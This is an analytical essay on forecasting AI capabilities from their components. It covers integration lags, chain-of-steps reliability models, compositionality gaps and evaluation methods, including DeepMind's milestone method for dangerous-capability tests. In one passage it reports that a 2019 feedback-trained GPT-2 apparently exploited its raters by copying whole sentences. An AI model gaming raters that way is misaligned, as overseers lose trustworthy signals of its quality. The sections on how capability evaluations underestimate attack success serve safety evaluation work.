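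Much of *What 2026 looks like* concerns what he called bureaucracies, systems in which several calls to a language model each do part of a job. One of his examples was an assistant that could search for a USB stick, compare prices and buy it. The table compares his main predictions about such systems with what happened:

| Prediction | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2022: developers build the first bureaucracies and software libraries for them, but these are not very useful yet | MRKL, ReAct and LangChain, a library for connecting models to tools, all appeared that year | Hit |
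| 2023: excitement and investment grow, but most of the new apps don't work | Plugins and Auto-GPT drew wide attention, and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15% on GAIA | Hit |
| 2024: some apps start to work, but models that write notes to themselves get distracted, even after training | Agents were still unreliable, but OpenAI's o1 showed that training could greatly improve long written reasoning | Partial hit |
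| 2025: AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts | This happened in late 2022 | Miss |
| 2025: developers focus on letting systems run longer before they answer | Reasoning models did this | Hit |
| 2026: assistants finally do useful economic work, thanks to methods developed for games | Agents did such work, but games were not the main route | Hit on timing, miss on method |

Others have judged the forecast favourably. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and found 19 correct, 9 partly correct or ambiguous and 7 wrong. The grader spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. Predictions about technology seemed more accurate than those about society, and the forecast as a whole underestimated what AI would be able to do. Astral Codex Ten adds that the expected rise in AI propaganda did not happen.

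Kokotajlo's forecast was more useful than the imagined component tracker's because it described a long period in which the combined systems existed but worked badly. He had no data on earlier lags, so its success doesn't show that such data would have helped. People still discuss his forecast because it turned out well, and they have forgotten many worse ones from 2021, so we can't estimate from this one case how often this kind of reasoning succeeds.

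His mistake about Diplomacy shows the risk of using one combination to predict another. The game requires players to negotiate in words and plan their moves, and he expected the system that mastered it to lead to working assistants a year later. He later said that Diplomacy had come sooner than he expected but "in a less generalizeable way". Someone who relied on the Diplomacy result to predict useful assistants would have expected them by the end of 2023, when the best agents still failed about 85 percent of the tasks on WebArena and GAIA.

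## Other combinations in the history of AI, set against patents

Researchers combined tool use and planning in language models within months, but agents took about three years to complete half of the tasks on two tests that need both. A forecaster needs more cases to judge whether that is typical of AI. In Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross took six of the most publicised AI advances of the previous thirty years and worked out how long the key algorithm and key dataset for each had already existed.

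### Six breakthroughs from 1994 to 2015

| Year | Advance | Key algorithm and its age | Key dataset and its age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Human-level recognition of spontaneous speech | Hidden Markov model, a statistical model of sequences: 10 years | Recordings of *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts: 3 years |
| 1997 | IBM's Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess | NegaScout, a method of searching through moves: 14 years | 700,000 grandmaster games: 6 years |
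| 2005 | Google translates Arabic and Chinese into English | Statistical machine translation: 17 years | 1.8 trillion words and word fragments from the web and news pages: under a year |
| 2011 | IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | Mixture of experts, which combines several models: 20 years | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and similar sites: 1 year |
| 2014 | Google's GoogLeNet recognises objects almost as well as people | Convolutional neural network: 25 years | ImageNet, about 1.5 million labelled images: 4 years |
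| 2015 | DeepMind's software matches people at 29 Atari games | Q-learning, a form of learning by trial and error: 23 years | A collection of more than 50 Atari games: 2 years |

The algorithms were about 18 years old on average, and the datasets were less than three years old. Wissner-Gross suggested that the algorithms behind many breakthroughs already exist in the literature, but that researchers can't make them work until they have enough good data.

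In all six cases the dataset arrived after the algorithm, so forecasters should count the time to integration from the dataset. GoogLeNet came 25 years after researchers proposed convolutional networks but only four years after ImageNet. Across the six cases, the lag between dataset and integration ranges from zero to six years and averages 2.7.

Computing power can also be the limiting component, although Wissner-Gross did not date it. GoogLeNet built on the success of AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained for five to six days on two graphics processors (*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2012). In a prologue to a later edition of the paper, they explained that the networks of the 1980s had needed far more labelled data and "hugely more computation". Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) puts more of the blame on hardware, because most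 of the necessary algorithms had existed for decades but the processors of the time were badly suited to the matrix multiplications that deep networks require.

The research group Epoch AI compared about a hundred image-recognition models and attributed roughly 45 percent of their progress to more computing power, 45 percent to better algorithms and only 10 percent to more data. This makes it unlikely that data explains all progress, but it doesn't refute Wissner-Gross, because Epoch AI measured progress on ImageNet after that dataset already existed.

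#### Why the short lags may mislead

Wissner-Gross dated each algorithm from its original proposal, even though the winning system used a later variant, but he dated the particular dataset that the system used. If he had dated the variants, the algorithms would have looked much newer. AlexNet, for example, depended on dropout, a then-recent technique that keeps a network from memorising its training data.

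People also create datasets when they are ready to use them. Google gathered its translation data in the same year as its breakthrough, so the lag of zero between the two probably reflects Google's own schedule. A forecaster outside the company could not have used the dataset's arrival to predict when the breakthrough would come.

The biggest weakness is the selection of cases. All six are famous successes, and Wissner-Gross picked the key components after he knew the result. The list leaves out large datasets that led to nothing and old algorithms that still don't work well with any dataset.

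He did make a forecast, which is a better test. He wrote that, given the right datasets, existing algorithms and hardware might be enough for machines to complete standardised exams or even pass the Turing test within a few years. According to Ethan Mollick, language models later did both. But they used the transformer, a network design that Google introduced in 2017, two years after the last of the six cases, so the list of components was arguably incomplete.

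Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* defends the emphasis on data. It describes researchers who spent about a year adjusting a different kind of network until it performed about as well as a transformer trained on the same data. If so, the transformer was one of several designs that could have worked. The essay also links four breakthroughs between 2012 (AlexNet) and 2024 (reasoning models) to new sources of data: labelled images, the text of the internet, human ratings, and "verifiers" such as calculators and compilers. Verifiers fit this account poorly because compilers are decades old. Something else must have made reasoning models possible in 2024, most likely that language models had become good enough to produce answers worth checking.

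### Six later combinations and an unfinished one

#### Tree search and deep networks

Go programs improved greatly after 2006, when researchers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many possible continuations. The programs were still poor at identifying which moves were worth considering. After AlexNet, two groups independently trained deep networks to predict experts' moves and published their results in December 2014. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) described networks that predicted up to 44 percent of moves. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) described a larger network that predicted 55 percent.

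Maddison and colleagues also connected their network to a tree search, a step they called "far from trivial". The network took 0.15 seconds to evaluate a batch of 128 positions, far too slow for a search that tried about 47,000 continuations a second. They kept the search running while the network evaluated positions, and added its results when they were ready. The combination beat the network alone in 87 percent of games.

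Ten months later, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui five games to none, the first win by a program against a professional (Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo*). AlphaGo had an additional network that predicted the winner, and it had improved by playing against itself. The ten months therefore include the time needed to add new components.

A stricter historian could date the joint demonstration much earlier. NeuroGo, a 1996 program, used a small convolutional network and, with an older search method, matched a standard Go program on a small board. Counting it would make the lag negative, unless the list of components specifies a large, deep network.

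#### Human feedback and language models

Researchers had used human preferences to train AI systems in simple simulated environments by 2017. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, which OpenAI had released earlier that year. People chose the best of four texts, and a second model learned to predict their choices. The researchers then trained GPT-2 to maximise

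*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log(*π*(*y*|*x*) / *ρ*(*y*|*x*))

Here *r* is the predicted human rating of text *y* as a response to prompt *x*, *π* is the probability the model now gives that text, and *ρ* is the probability the original model gave it. The second term penalises the model for drifting from ordinary language to get a higher rating, and *β* sets the size of the penalty.

After the model was trained on 5,000 human comparisons, people preferred its writing style to the original model's 86 percent of the time. Its summaries were less impressive because it mostly copied whole sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that it was exploiting the raters, who could check copied sentences quickly.

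In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback, the default model in its service for developers. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. OpenAI had been beta testing such models since January 2021, and it submitted the paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), in March 2022. The lag varies by up to 14 months depending on which of these dates is used.

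#### Written reasoning and reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards for good results. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, combined a simple form of it with chain-of-thought reasoning only two months after the chain-of-thought paper:

1. The model writes out its reasoning for many questions and answers them.
2. If an answer is wrong, the model sees the correct one as a hint and tries to write reasoning that leads to it.
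3. The researchers keep the reasoning that ended in a correct answer and discard the rest.
4. They train the original model on what they kept, and repeat the process with the improved model.

After this training, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 72.5 percent on a test of common sense. A model 30 times larger, trained to answer directly, scored 73.0 percent.

OpenAI did this on a much larger scale with o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on AIME, a difficult exam for American high school students, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o. o1-preview, the early version released to the public the same day, solved 44.6 percent. Of the two o1 models, only the unreleased one met a pass mark of half the problems in September 2024.

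#### Screenshots, mouse and keyboard

By April 2024 researchers could use *OSWorld* (2024) to test models that looked at a computer's screen and operated its mouse and keyboard. Computer science students who had not seen the tasks before scored 72.4 percent. Early commercial systems did poorly on a similar test, *OSUniverse* (2025). Anthropic's model from October 2024 scored 28.4 percent in its best run, and OpenAI's from March 2025 scored 47.8 percent.

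AIgazine reports that a system combining GPT-5 with Claude Opus 4.5 reached 72.6 percent on OSWorld in December 2025. Future Humanism dates the first single model above the human score to 5 March 2026, when OpenAI reported 75 percent for GPT-5.4. Both are secondary sources, and the December result exceeds the human score by less than a point. They still narrow the estimate for tool use and planning from at most four years and seven months to about three years and eleven months, measured from January 2022 to when agents reached the human score.

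*OSWorld2.0* is a harder test, with 108 tasks that take people a median of 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 used an average of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 on the original test.

#### Language models and robots

Language models have directed robots since SayCan in April 2022, but SayCan only chose among skills the robot had already learned. Models did much worse when they had to control the movements themselves. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) tested this. With direct control of a simulated robot arm, the best model completed 5.5 percent of kitchen tasks. No model could make a humanoid robot stand up from the floor.

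Two months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which was much better at spatial reasoning. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm the following week and had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks robot-control systems by their odds of beating a reference system. The top-ranked system's odds rose 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and more than ninefold in the next three months.

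In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at ten tasks, including every attempt to play a melody on a toy piano. However, no model put any laundry into a washing machine, and together the models got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts. With a real two-armed robot, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2 percent of the time on 16 tasks, up from 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026).

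Robotics also shows that a list of required components made in advance can be wrong. The designer of a set of challenges for humanoid robots told Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. A company then did both with cameras alone. A forecaster who had listed force sensing as a requirement would have thought these tasks were still out of reach.

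#### Proof checkers and continual learning

By March 2022, researchers had also combined language models with proof checkers, which verify every step of a mathematical argument. Zelikman and colleagues cite a system that wrote proofs for the checker Lean. The system needed a model already trained on mathematics and many attempts at each problem. Their account gives only the latest possible date for when the two were shown working together.

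Continual learning is a slower case. A deployed model with this ability would keep improving from its own work without its developer having to train a new version. Neural networks have always learned from new examples, and OpenAI had deployed early InstructGPT models by January 2021, so both components have existed since at least then. Yet Artificial Analysis' humanoid test relied on a substitute. Each model practised a task five times and could keep only its notes and code to read before the scored attempts, while the model itself did not change. Continual learning therefore counts as censored here, with a wait of almost six years so far.

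### The lags side by side

Each lag in the table starts when the limiting component arrived. The lag for robots starts on the same date as the lag for tool use, when language models began to reason in steps.

| Combination | Limiting component | Lag to joint demonstration | Lag to reliable integration, with pass mark | Sources of the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search and deep networks | Large deep networks, 2012 | About 2 years (December 2014) | About 3 years (October 2015): beats a professional | Krizhevsky and colleagues; Maddison and colleagues; Hassabis |
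| Human feedback and language models | GPT-2, 2019 | Under 9 months (September 2019) | 2 to 3 years (January 2022): default model in OpenAI's service | Ziegler and colleagues; OpenAI |
| Written reasoning and reinforcement learning | Chain-of-thought prompting, January 2022 | 2 months (March 2022) | 2 years 8 months (September 2024): half of AIME problems | Wei and colleagues; Zelikman and colleagues; OpenAI |
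| Screenshots, mouse and keyboard | Models that understand screenshots, by April 2024 | Unknown (by April 2024) | At least 1 year 8 months (December 2025): human score on OSWorld | *OSWorld*; AIgazine |
| Language models and robots | Step-by-step reasoning, January 2022 | 3 months (April 2022) | 4 years 10 months (November 2026): half of attempts with a simulated humanoid | Wei and colleagues; Ahn and colleagues; Artificial Analysis |
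| Language models and proof checkers | Unknown | Unknown (by March 2022) | Unknown | Zelikman and colleagues |
| Continual learning in deployed models | Deployed language models, by January 2021 | Unknown | Almost 6 years so far, censored | OpenAI |

The five combinations with a date for reliable integration took about 2.9 years on average. If we include the time spent waiting for continual learning and assume a constant hazard rate, the expected wait rises to about 4.1 years. One unfinished case makes that much difference because only five are finished.

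The choice of limiting component matters just as much. If the limiting component for robots was the spatial reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, the lag to reliable integration was less than three months instead of almost five years. Either figure is defensible, but in 2022 a forecaster had little reason to think spatial reasoning was the missing component.

### Comparison with patents

AI components took between two months and two years to be demonstrated together. These times can't be compared with patents because there is no figure for how long technologies typically take to be combined in a patent.

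The next stage can be compared roughly. The take-off lag starts with the first patent to combine two technologies, so its closest match in AI is the time from joint demonstration to reliable integration. That time averages about 2.4 years for the five dated combinations, counting screen control from April 2024. The average take-off lag for patents is 5.9 years.

The two figures still measure different things. Take-off depends on how often inventors reuse a pairing, while reliable integration requires only one system to pass a test. Patent researchers also applied the same rule to 10,782 pairings, while the AI cases are a few well-known ones with different pass marks. Stricter marks, such as success at loading a dishwasher, would make the AI average longer.

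The spread of the lags is more informative for the third premise. The standard deviation is about 1.4 years in AI, less than half the 3.1 years for patents. But relative to the average lag, the spread is similar, at 58 percent in AI and 53 percent in patents. The lags in AI may therefore be shorter without being more predictable. Five cases are too few to establish this, but they give no reason to treat the AI lags as more regular.

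### Why AI could be faster or slower

AI developers can connect components unusually easily because language models can read and write the text and code that other software uses. SayCan, ReAct and the robot arm that painted a bridge all depended on this ability. The model can often write the connection itself. Berman and colleagues report that, on a good run, a chat model without robotics training could write and download its own tools and slowly walk a four-legged robot through a maze.

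Researchers also share much of their work. Donoho's *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) attributes the speed of AI research to shared data, shared code and public contests with a common score, which together let a researcher rerun or modify someone else's experiment within minutes of hearing about it. Zelikman and colleagues chose the language model GPT-J for their experiment partly because its parameters and training code were public. Donoho offers an explanation but does not measure integration lags. Companies have also become more secretive about their best models. Ziegler and colleagues released code that worked only with a smaller version of GPT-2, and OpenAI chose not to show users o1's full reasoning.

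The most important difference may be that one training run can improve many skills at once. Playground reports that general language models now rank first and second, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. If a single new model supplies both the missing component and the ability to use it, the warning period could be as short as a week, the time between GPT-6 Astra's release and its first painting.

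Unreliable parts slow integration. In a robot task, an error in finding, gripping or moving an object can ruin the whole attempt. Adding a capable component can even make a system worse. When Berman and colleagues had language models supervise a program trained to move a robot arm, the combination performed worse than the program alone on tasks the program could already do. The drop in performance was smaller with newer models, and the strongest ones helped with tasks the program could not do by itself.

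Combinations can also need too much computing or run too slowly, as Maddison and colleagues found with Go. Berman and colleagues paused their simulator while the models chose each action, because balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 decisions a second and the models made only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. The models would have to be at least 200 times faster to keep up. Extra training does not always take much computing, however. OpenAI used less than 2 percent as much computing to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT as it had used to train GPT-3.

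The advantages mostly help developers get a first version working, while unreliable parts and slow models delay a version people can depend on. That would explain why AI combinations often appear within months and then take years to become reliable. It also means a faster or more accurate model can end several of these waits at once, so forecasters should not treat them as independent.

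## Whether scores on components predict performance of the whole

Suppose a task has *n* steps, an agent succeeds at each with probability *p*, and any failure ruins the attempt. If the steps are independent, the agent completes the task with probability

*P* = *p*ⁿ

Premise five holds exactly in this model, because anyone who knows *p* and *n* can calculate how well the whole will work. But *P* can change much faster than *p*:

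| Success per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | almost 0 |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Raising the success rate per step from 80 to 95 percent, an increase of less than a fifth, makes a ten-step task more than five times as likely to succeed.

### Gradual progress and sudden danger

Some people argue that AI could become dangerous suddenly even if it improves gradually, because an attack may need dozens of things to go right. If each step is somewhat unreliable, almost every attempt fails, but a modest improvement in reliability makes most attempts succeed. Many of the necessary abilities also depend on general skill, so several could become good enough at about the same time. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) similarly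 notes that a slightly lower error rate can greatly improve an agent's performance on a long task, and that the jump can look like a new ability emerging.

How sudden the change is depends on the length of the task and the speed of progress. If *p* rises by one percentage point a month, the success rate on the ten-step task takes 15 months to go from 11 to 60 percent, while the rate on the hundred-step task goes from 0.6 to 37 percent in only four months.

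The usual reply is that only the success rate on the whole task jumps. A forecaster who measures *p*, the success rate on each step, can see it rise from 90 to 95 percent while nearly every hundred-step attempt still fails, and can calculate how often those attempts would succeed if *p* reached 99 percent.

This is a good reply if the steps form such a chain, but the forecaster needs to measure *p* very precisely. Suppose evaluators test a typical step 100 times and see 95 successes. The 95 percent confidence interval for *p* runs from about 0.89 to 0.98, so the ten-step task could succeed anywhere from about 30 to 80 percent of the time. The reply also fails if nobody is measuring one of the necessary steps.

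### Estimating rare successes from milestones

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a version of the chain calculation to estimate success rates on tasks that their agents almost never completed. Running the whole task is inefficient because, if an agent succeeds once in 400 attempts on average, there is a 78 percent chance that 100 attempts will all fail.

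Their milestone method divides the task into steps. Evaluators start the agent at the beginning of each step, as if it had already completed the earlier ones, and multiply the success rates:

*P* = *P*(*M*₁) × *P*(*M*₂ | *M*₁) × … × *P*(*M*ₙ | *M*ₙ₋₁)

Here *P*(*M*₂ | *M*₁) is the probability of completing the second milestone after completing the first. The steps can differ in difficulty, but the task must require all of them, in that order.

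In *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark and colleagues illustrate the advantage of testing steps separately with two steps that each succeed one time in 20. Of 100 complete runs, about 95 fail at the first step, so only about five test the second. Testing each step 100 times takes roughly the same computing power, and in a simulation this reduced the variance of the estimate by a factor of 9.5.

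If the agent could not complete a milestone, Phuong and colleagues had a human expert guide it. The model proposed several possible actions, ranked by how likely it was to produce them, and the expert chose the first one that would make progress. Choosing option *i* multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first option and 1/6 for the second. Even an easy action therefore halves the estimate, so an agent whose first choice is right ten times in a row gets an estimate of 1 in 1,024, although it needed no help.

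Højmark and colleagues tested both methods on ten tasks, mostly from GAIA, the test of general assistants. They chose tasks in which later steps depended heavily on earlier ones, which should favour the milestone method. They ran GPT-4o 100 times on each complete task and 100 times on each milestone, but used GPT-3.5 Turbo instead for some easier tasks.

The milestone method worked well when a run counted as successful only if the agent submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order. The true success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5 percent interval on one of ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the true rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated it. The expert-guided estimates were too low on every task and correlated little with the true rates.

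An attacker cares only about the final result, so the second way of scoring is the relevant one for safety. Underestimates are also the more dangerous error, since they make a system look safer than it is.

The estimates were too low because agents did not need to follow the expected route. One model solved a problem in marathons per hour instead of kilometres per hour. Another task had a step with 12 possible answers, so an agent that failed the earlier steps could still guess correctly one time in 12. In one of DeepMind's own tasks, an agent could install web software before or after signing up for an online service, but the milestones allowed only one order.

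Testing steps separately can also make an agent look too capable. In the task with the lowest estimate, the agent did worse when it had to build on its own work. Only 7 of 100 attempts passed the first milestone, and all seven had produced poor work. When the researchers started the second milestone from a good solution written by a person, they estimated a success rate of 4.3 percent for the whole task, but the true rate was 1 percent.

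### Retries and shared causes

An agent that can recover from errors may do far better than the chain model predicts. Suppose it succeeds at each of ten steps 80 percent of the time, notices every failure and can retry each failed step once. Retrying raises its success rate to 96 percent per step, and from 11 to 66 percent on the whole task. The chain model can include recovery only if evaluators measure how often the agent notices and corrects its mistakes.

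The cost of a failure matters even more when an agent can make many attempts. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, compare two extreme cases. Let *B* be the total number of attempts at individual steps. While success is rare, an agent completes all *n* steps with a probability of about

- *Bp*ⁿ if every failure sends it back to the start
- (*Bp*)ⁿ/*n*! if it keeps all its progress.

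Agents with the same component scores can have very different chances of finishing a task, depending on whether they keep their progress after a failure. If an agent has a 5 percent chance of success at each of four steps and makes 100 attempts in total, it has a 74 percent chance of finishing when it keeps its progress, but less than a 0.1 percent chance when every failure sends it back to the start. A forecaster would therefore have to know, for example, whether a hacker who fails at one step gets locked out of the network or can try again.

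Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this analysis to one of DeepMind's tests from 2024, a four-step task called "Implement paper". Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra had each failed all ten attempts at every step. Phuong and colleagues estimated that one complete run had less than a 1 in 2,700 chance of success. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts an agent could make while evaluators remained 97.5 percent confident that its chance of finishing was at most 1 percent. The limit was 185 attempts if failures erased all progress, but only 10 if the agent kept its progress.

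Even those limits assume that the success rates from the tests still apply whatever happened earlier. The limits fail if several steps depend on the same hidden cause. Suppose ten steps all succeed when the agent understands some unfamiliar software and all fail when it doesn't. If it understands the software 80 percent of the time, it completes the task 80 percent of the time, although multiplying the success rates for the ten steps would give 11 percent.

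### Knowing both answers but failing the combined question

Agents can also do worse than the chain model predicts, because carrying a result from one step to the next is itself an ability. In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues found that GPT-3 models often answered two questions correctly but failed a question that combined them. They called this the compositionality gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the gap in newer models by taking the combined questions for which a model got both steps right and calculating the share it still got wrong.

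Their 18 tasks included going from a book to its author and then to the author's year of birth. They compared a wide range of models on four of the tasks:

| Model | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini, a reasoning model | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | 31% |

Larger models did better, but the improvement slowed, and the gap did not shrink between the Llama 3 models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. The results for a version with 3 billion parameters are especially hard to reconcile with premise five, because across the 18 tasks, how often it got both steps right had no correlation with how often it also got the combined question right.

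Models' errors on combined questions show where the process fails. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on 20 combined questions. Each model correctly answered at least 19 of the 20 questions in each single-step set, but only 11 or 12 of the combined questions in their original wording. When asked for the capital of Hamlet's country, for example, a model might stop at the intermediate answer, "Denmark". According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers who looked inside models similarly found that a model often retrieves the intermediate answer correctly, but its later layers don't use it.

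Newly learned facts seem particularly hard to combine. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models failed to combine two invented facts that researchers had taught them, but could combine an invented fact with a real one they had already learned. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models recalled single facts about a held-out group of people with up to 97 percent accuracy, but could almost never combine these facts, for example to give the birthday of someone's friend. A new component may therefore be less useful in combination than its test score suggests.

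Some of the gap is a measurement problem. *Composition Collapse* (2026) points out that a model can answer a question correctly once without knowing the fact reliably. If it then fails the combined question, the cause may be unreliable knowledge rather than an inability to combine facts. Evaluators can reduce this problem by asking each single-fact question in several wordings.

#### How the gap has changed

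Newer models are much better at combining facts without writing out their reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested this with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7 percent of two-step questions and 3.9 percent of three-step questions, while Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 percent and 34 percent. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions.

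These figures give a rough check on the chain model. If Gemini 3 Pro's 60 percent on two-step questions came from independent steps, each step would succeed about 77 percent of the time. Gemini should then answer 46 percent of three-step questions and 36 percent of four-step ones. Its actual scores were 34 percent and close to chance. The comparison is inexact because the longer questions also used somewhat different facts, but performance fell faster than independent errors would explain. Gemini may run out of computation when it has to answer immediately. Listing the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, which gave it more room to compute but no information, raised its three-step score from 18 to 34 percent.

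Two of the questions came from a forecast by the researcher Leo Gao. In January 2023 he predicted that language models would still struggle to combine facts without written reasoning, and he chose test questions for 2026. One asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Euler died. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got it right in all 128 attempts. The harder question asked for the element whose atomic number is the sum of Euler's age at death and the number of faces on a cube. Gemini 3 Pro got it right 80 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.5 got it wrong in all 128 attempts. Their perfect scores on the easier question could not have predicted this difference.

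Agents can usually write down intermediate results, so this kind of failure should matter less for them. The small gap for o4-mini is consistent with this, although OpenAI has not published enough about the model to identify the cause. But agents still have to notice which earlier result they need and use it correctly, and how well they do this seems to depend heavily on training.

### Training models to combine their skills

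Reinforcement learning is a major part of how companies train agents, but researchers disagree about whether it can teach a model to combine skills it already has.

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills, then tested them on problems requiring both. A model might practise finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and the roots of a polynomial, then have to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. Training improved the separate skills but did little for the combined problems. Three months later, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion with a different task. After reinforcement learning, their models could apply one text-changing function to the output of another, which they consider a new skill built from old ones.

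The examples a model saw before reinforcement learning may explain part of the disagreement. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small model to do arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols. Some versions practised only the separate skills, while others also saw problems in which the answer to one part fed into a second part. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts then greatly improved the versions that had seen two-part problems, but did not improve the others at all. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result.

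Training models on short combinations can help them with longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) compared ordinary training with training on pairs of linked problems, then tested models on chains of three. Training on pairs raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 40 to 69 percent and that of a 30-billion-parameter model from 58 to 78 percent. *Composition Collapse* found much weaker transfer between chains of different lengths when models combined facts, so the benefit may depend on the task.

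The arrangement of the steps matters as well as their number. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied a game in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. Models first learned solutions that split the work evenly between two smaller calculations. They mastered long, lopsided calculations later, and remained unreliable on some that had the same number of levels as calculations they could do.

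#### Equal components, unequal wholes

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that bears most directly on premise five. The researchers trained one copy of a model on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and another copy, for the same number of training steps, on complete tasks made of many operations. Both copies learned the single operations, but only the one trained on complete tasks became much better at complete tasks.

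The difference was largest when the model had to work through several branches of a calculation and merge the results. The original model and both trained copies scored almost perfectly on the individual steps. On longer complete tasks, the copy trained on single steps fell to nearly zero, while the copy trained on complete tasks did much better, though its score also dropped as the tasks got longer. A forecaster who tracked only component scores could not have told these models apart, and would have no warning of the improvement if a company trained its next model on complete tasks.

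He and colleagues also derived a limit on how often the whole can fail:

*P*(failure) ≤ *C* × *ε*

Here *ε* is the error rate on single-step tests. *C* measures how well those tests cover the situations that arise in the complete task, and with perfect coverage it equals the number of steps. A model with a 1 percent error rate would then fail a ten-step task at most 10 percent of the time. But if some situation is ten times as common in the complete task as in the tests, *C* rises to at least 100, and the limit becomes 100 percent, which guarantees nothing. A situation that never appears in the tests, such as a choice between several branches, can cause failures even if the model scores perfectly on every single-step test.

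These experiments used fairly small models and mostly artificial tasks, so larger models may combine skills more easily. But He and colleagues found the same pattern in a small trial with software tools, where training on requests that needed one tool call did not carry over well to requests that needed several.

### Predicting agent scores from cheaper questions

The best evidence for premise five comes from PACE, the work by Song and colleagues that lists eleven abilities agents need. They tried to predict a model's score on an expensive agent test from its answers to 100 questions that don't involve running an agent, chosen from 19 existing tests of abilities such as reasoning, planning and writing code. To check each prediction, they chose the questions and fitted a formula using 13 of 14 models, then predicted the score of the model they had left out.

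| Agent test | Average error, in percentage points | Pairs of models ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 2.1 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (fixing software, with images) | 2.2 | 85% |
| SWT-bench (writing software tests) | 5.1 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 84% |

The questions cost less than 1 percent as much as the full agent tests. A company could use them to decide which versions of a model to evaluate in full.

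PACE does not measure the parts of a task and add them up. SWE-bench Verified requires an agent to fix software from a written description, yet 65 of the 100 questions chosen to predict scores on it involved understanding images, and only 7 involved writing code. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models could already handle the coding questions, so those questions did little to separate strong models from weak ones. The image questions presumably worked because models that are good at one difficult thing tend to be good at others. This makes the image questions of little use for finding out what an agent still needs in order to fix software.

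The method also needs agent scores from earlier models to fit its formula. If every earlier model scored zero on a dangerous task, there would be no successes to fit, and the formula could not predict when the first one would come. All 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, were released around the same time and ran in the same scaffold. Song and colleagues warn that errors may grow for models with a different design or training method. A test that fitted the formula to one year's models and predicted the next year's scores would be more relevant to forecasting.

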